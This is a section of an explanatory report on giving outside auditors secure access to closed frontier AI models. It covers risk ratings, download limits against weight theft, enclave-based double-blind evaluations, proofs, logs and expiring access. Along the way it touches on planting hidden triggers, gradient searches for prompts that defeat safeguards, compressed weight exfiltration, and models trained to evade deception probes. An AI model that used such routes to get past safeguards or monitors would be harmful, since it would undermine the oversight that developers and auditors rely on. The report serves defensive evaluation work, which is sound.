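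### What could go wrong

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has mapped the risks of giving outside evaluators access to closed models. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI companies. Google supported the project.

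The paper defines seven risks and rates how much each type of access contributes to them. It also rates "weaponisation", the real-world harm that someone could do with the model afterwards. The table shows three of the access types.

| Risk | What happens | Outputs only | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or trains a replica on the model's outputs | Medium | High | Medium |
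| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
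| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's password or key | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Someone exploits access that should have ended | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |

"High" means the attack would be much harder without this type of access, not that the attack is likely. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route.

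The ratings for reading internals are probably too high for a service that returns only activations. Hurel and colleagues put activations and weights in the same category, and their high rating for theft refers to copying weights directly. But their rating of "not applicable" for access persistence seems too low, since an account left open after an audit could still reveal activations.

The report describes some of its threats as hypothetical and its ratings as indicative. Companies disclose few incidents, and most of the report's examples come from outside AI auditing. One example of stolen credentials is a 2025 attack on customers of the software company Salesforce, in which thieves used access tokens belonging to a connected AI chatbot. LLaMA is the report's main example of a model that leaked after its developer gave it to researchers.

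### Running experiments without releasing the weights

The most useful safeguard is an interface like NDIF's, which returns results instead of the model's weights. The host can stop a user at any time, and changes to activations need only last for one run. For fine-tuning, the host can make a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards.

A company would have to build and maintain the interface for its own software and chips. Anthropic could start from its internal system, but a tool built for trusted colleagues needs stronger protection before outsiders can use it.

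An interface doesn't protect the model if users can save anything they like. The host has to block requests for the weights and confine users' code so that it can't reach other parts of the system. Even then, results can reveal something about the weights. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered part of a commercial model without direct access to its files.

In NDIF's 2024 plan, Bau also proposed protecting closed models with contracts that forbid users to extract weights and with limits on how much data users can download. He expected that researchers could do all their legitimate work with very small downloads. The long downloads in the European pilot suggest that many researchers would have to change how they work.

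### Limits on outgoing data

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever method they used. A limit on outgoing data is therefore useful even when the company has overlooked a weakness elsewhere.

Suppose a model has *P* weights stored at *b* bytes each, and *n* users can each download *d* bytes a day. If they all worked together to take the weights, they would need at least:

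*T* = *Pb* / (*nd*) days

A model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each is 2 terabytes. A hundred users who each downloaded 1 gigabyte a day could download that much data in 20 days. At 50 megabytes a day each, they would need 400 days, and a single user would need about 110 years. Attackers could shorten these times by compressing the weights, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), so a company should leave a wide margin when it sets download limits.

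The limit also burdens honest researchers. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, one token's activations take up about 16 kilobytes per layer.

| Daily limit per user | Time for 100 users to move 2 terabytes | Activations one user can download per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 20 days | One layer for about 61,000 tokens |
| 50 megabytes | 400 days | One layer for about 3,000 tokens |

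At the lower limit, downloading one layer's activations for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens would take more than five months. Researchers can avoid most of this delay by analysing the activations on the company's machines. A simple probe trained there has one weight per activation, so it takes up about 16 kilobytes, and its score for each prompt is a few bytes. A sparse autoencoder of several gigabytes would have to stay on the server, where researchers could still use it.

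Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, introduced in May 2025 as part of measures against non-state attackers. These limits make unusually large transfers easier to notice and stop. A company with many customers has to let a lot of text out, but a separate inspection service with a few dozen users could set a far lower limit.

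The limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account, or one person could get around it by opening many accounts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits with identity checks and a way to withdraw access quickly. It also suggests that the server should send data out only in response to a request.

### What a rival can learn within the limit

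Data limits protect a model's weights because the weights are large, but they are less effective against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the protected model's answers. At about four bytes per token, 50 megabytes holds some 12 million tokens of those answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models by sending them large numbers of automated requests.

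An inspection service that returns only the answers any customer can buy adds little to the risk that a rival will use them to train its own model. Returning raw reasoning or the probabilities of possible next words adds more risk, because it gives the rival more to train on. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies limit evaluators' access to what their task requires, review patterns of requests and ban evaluators from collecting answers for training. Limiting the number of answers would be more effective than limiting the number of bytes.

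A model's design is even easier to carry away, because an auditor could write it on one page or remember it. The length of a list of activations shows how wide a layer is, and a set of hook points can show how many layers there are and how they connect. The service can hide some of this by returning only scores, but researchers need to know a good deal about a model's structure to interpret its activations.

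To protect information like this, companies have to rely mostly on people and contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of their own organisation's competitive decisions. Non-disclosure agreements and waiting periods can also discourage an auditor from taking a design to a rival. If an auditor does so anyway, a court can award damages, but the rival will still know the design.

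### Secure rooms

Auditors can also work in a room that the company controls, on computers from which they can't copy files. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site visits to remote access because the company keeps full control of its weights and training data. Visits suit work that needs unusually deep access, such as examining training data and internals together.

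Inspection rooms are expensive and serve few people. Auditors have to travel, and the company needs staff to supervise them. Visits across borders are also difficult because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Tlaie and Farrell note that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. They recommend voluntary visits until governments agree on such a body.

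A secure room can stop auditors from taking files out but not from remembering the ideas they learn there, and it lets the company closely watch what they test. It is also only as secure as the computers inside it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings meant to protect models from the most advanced state attackers. They keep systems strictly separate and use links that carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks companies could build these data centers with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilots. The data centers have fixed software and limited connections, which would be awkward for interpretability researchers, whose tools change every few months.

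### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company operating the machine shouldn't be able to read it. During an audit, an enclave can hide the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. If the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the model to pass them.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how such an audit works:

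1. One side rents the machine. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no special access to what is inside.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software that the enclave has loaded. Both sides compare this with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either side can hide secret parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
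5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this, first tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data in place of real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time.

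The first tests of a real closed model came in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from an earlier generation. The two evaluators were AVERI, the AI auditing group, and Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

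Google couldn't see the prompts or answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. But the protection was weaker than the full design:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google's own services signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. An enclave normally protects users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. Here, the cloud provider also owned the model under test.
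- The model ran on a single GPU. Larger models need many, and the timing of messages between them could leak information.

According to *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), enclaves in general remain open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Enclaves seem to add little computing overhead, under 5% according to an Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite. Paying the lawyers and engineers who have to agree on the code costs more than the extra computing.

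The pilot tested only the model's outputs. The same method could work for internals, with the auditor's code reading activations inside the enclave and releasing only a score. An auditor could then test for deception with a probe kept secret from the developer, who couldn't train the model to evade it. The two sides would still have to limit what the code may release, because an enclave will send out activations or even weights if both sides approve code that does so.

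The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also signed an agreement with OpenMined to research confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. For example, it can prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular test score. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the auditor doesn't have to trust those machines.

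These proofs require a lot of extra computation. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell were unsure whether the proofs could work for the largest language models. They also thought homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models.

Proofs are also a poor fit for exploration, because an auditor has to specify the calculation in advance and interpretability researchers often decide what to examine next after seeing the last result. And a valid proof of a score doesn't show that the test was good.

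A simpler tool that is already practical is a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file. The developer calculates it and gives it to the auditor before the test. Someone who later checks the file against the hash can tell whether the developer has replaced the file. To show that customers receive the same model, the developer would also have to let someone check the machines that serve those customers.

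### Logs and access that expires

A log of every request helps the developer notice bulk downloads and work out what happened after a leak. Tlaie and Farrell suggest tamper-evident records, so that neither side can change them unnoticed. Logs are cheap to store, but somebody has to read them, and a detailed log would let the developer see what the auditor is looking for. To avoid this, the developer could see only the amount of data leaving, while an independent body keeps the full log and opens it if something goes wrong.

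Access should end automatically on a fixed date. This costs almost nothing and keeps attackers from using forgotten accounts. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and a checklist for the end of each audit. None of these measures stops someone who steals a key while it still works, as happened to METR in March. Expiry can't delete data a user has already downloaded, and it can prevent auditors from rechecking a result, so contracts should include a way to reopen access.

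### Do published features help people remove safeguards?

For an open-weight model, a feature dictionary probably adds little danger, because anyone who could use it to switch off refusals can fine-tune the model instead. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. They also describe WormGPT, a chatbot launched for criminals in 2023, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on data about malware.

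Changing a closed model's activations can also weaken its safeguards, as Anthropic's experiment on test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview showed. But someone with only a published list of features can't change anything inside the model.

Gradients are more dangerous to share than feature descriptions because an attacker could use gradients, as auditors do, to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Such a prompt is short enough to stay under any data limit, and it may also work on the version customers use.

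Hurel and colleagues rate reading internals as a medium risk for both safety bypass and weaponisation. They base this on expert opinion and research on related attacks, not on measurements of how much interpretability data helps an attacker. They rate access to outputs alone as a high risk for safety bypass, because people can look for weaknesses by sending prompts.

### What companies could safely allow now

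Companies could already make several kinds of inspection reasonably safe against ordinary thieves and careless users. In the table, the weights stay on the company's machines unless otherwise noted.

| Kind of inspection | Reasonably safe now? | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Running agreed measurements and releasing only scores | Yes | The auditor needs evidence that the right model ran |
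| Reading selected activations | Yes, for identified users | Low data limits; some of the design will become known |
| Changing activations for one run | Yes, for vetted users | Confined code, and a check on harmful outputs |
| Using gradients or fine-tuning | Only for a few trusted auditors | They could find or create ways around the safeguards |
| Collecting activations in bulk | Only if the analysis stays on the company's machines | Downloads would be too large to distinguish from theft |
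| Holding a copy of the weights | No | The company can't take back a leaked copy |

These judgements are based on how the safeguards work and on a few pilots, because no developer of a closed frontier model has published results from a service that lets outsiders read the model's activations. A company could start with a small group of auditors, a low data limit and a model it already sells, then raise the limit if it finds no problems in the logs.

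Protecting a model from a determined state is much harder. Spies could recruit an auditor or attack the company directly. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections for less capable attackers. If a company can't protect its weights from a state even when no outsiders have access, refusing auditors won't make them safe. The company should still keep auditors' systems separate from the machines that store the original weights, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the other.
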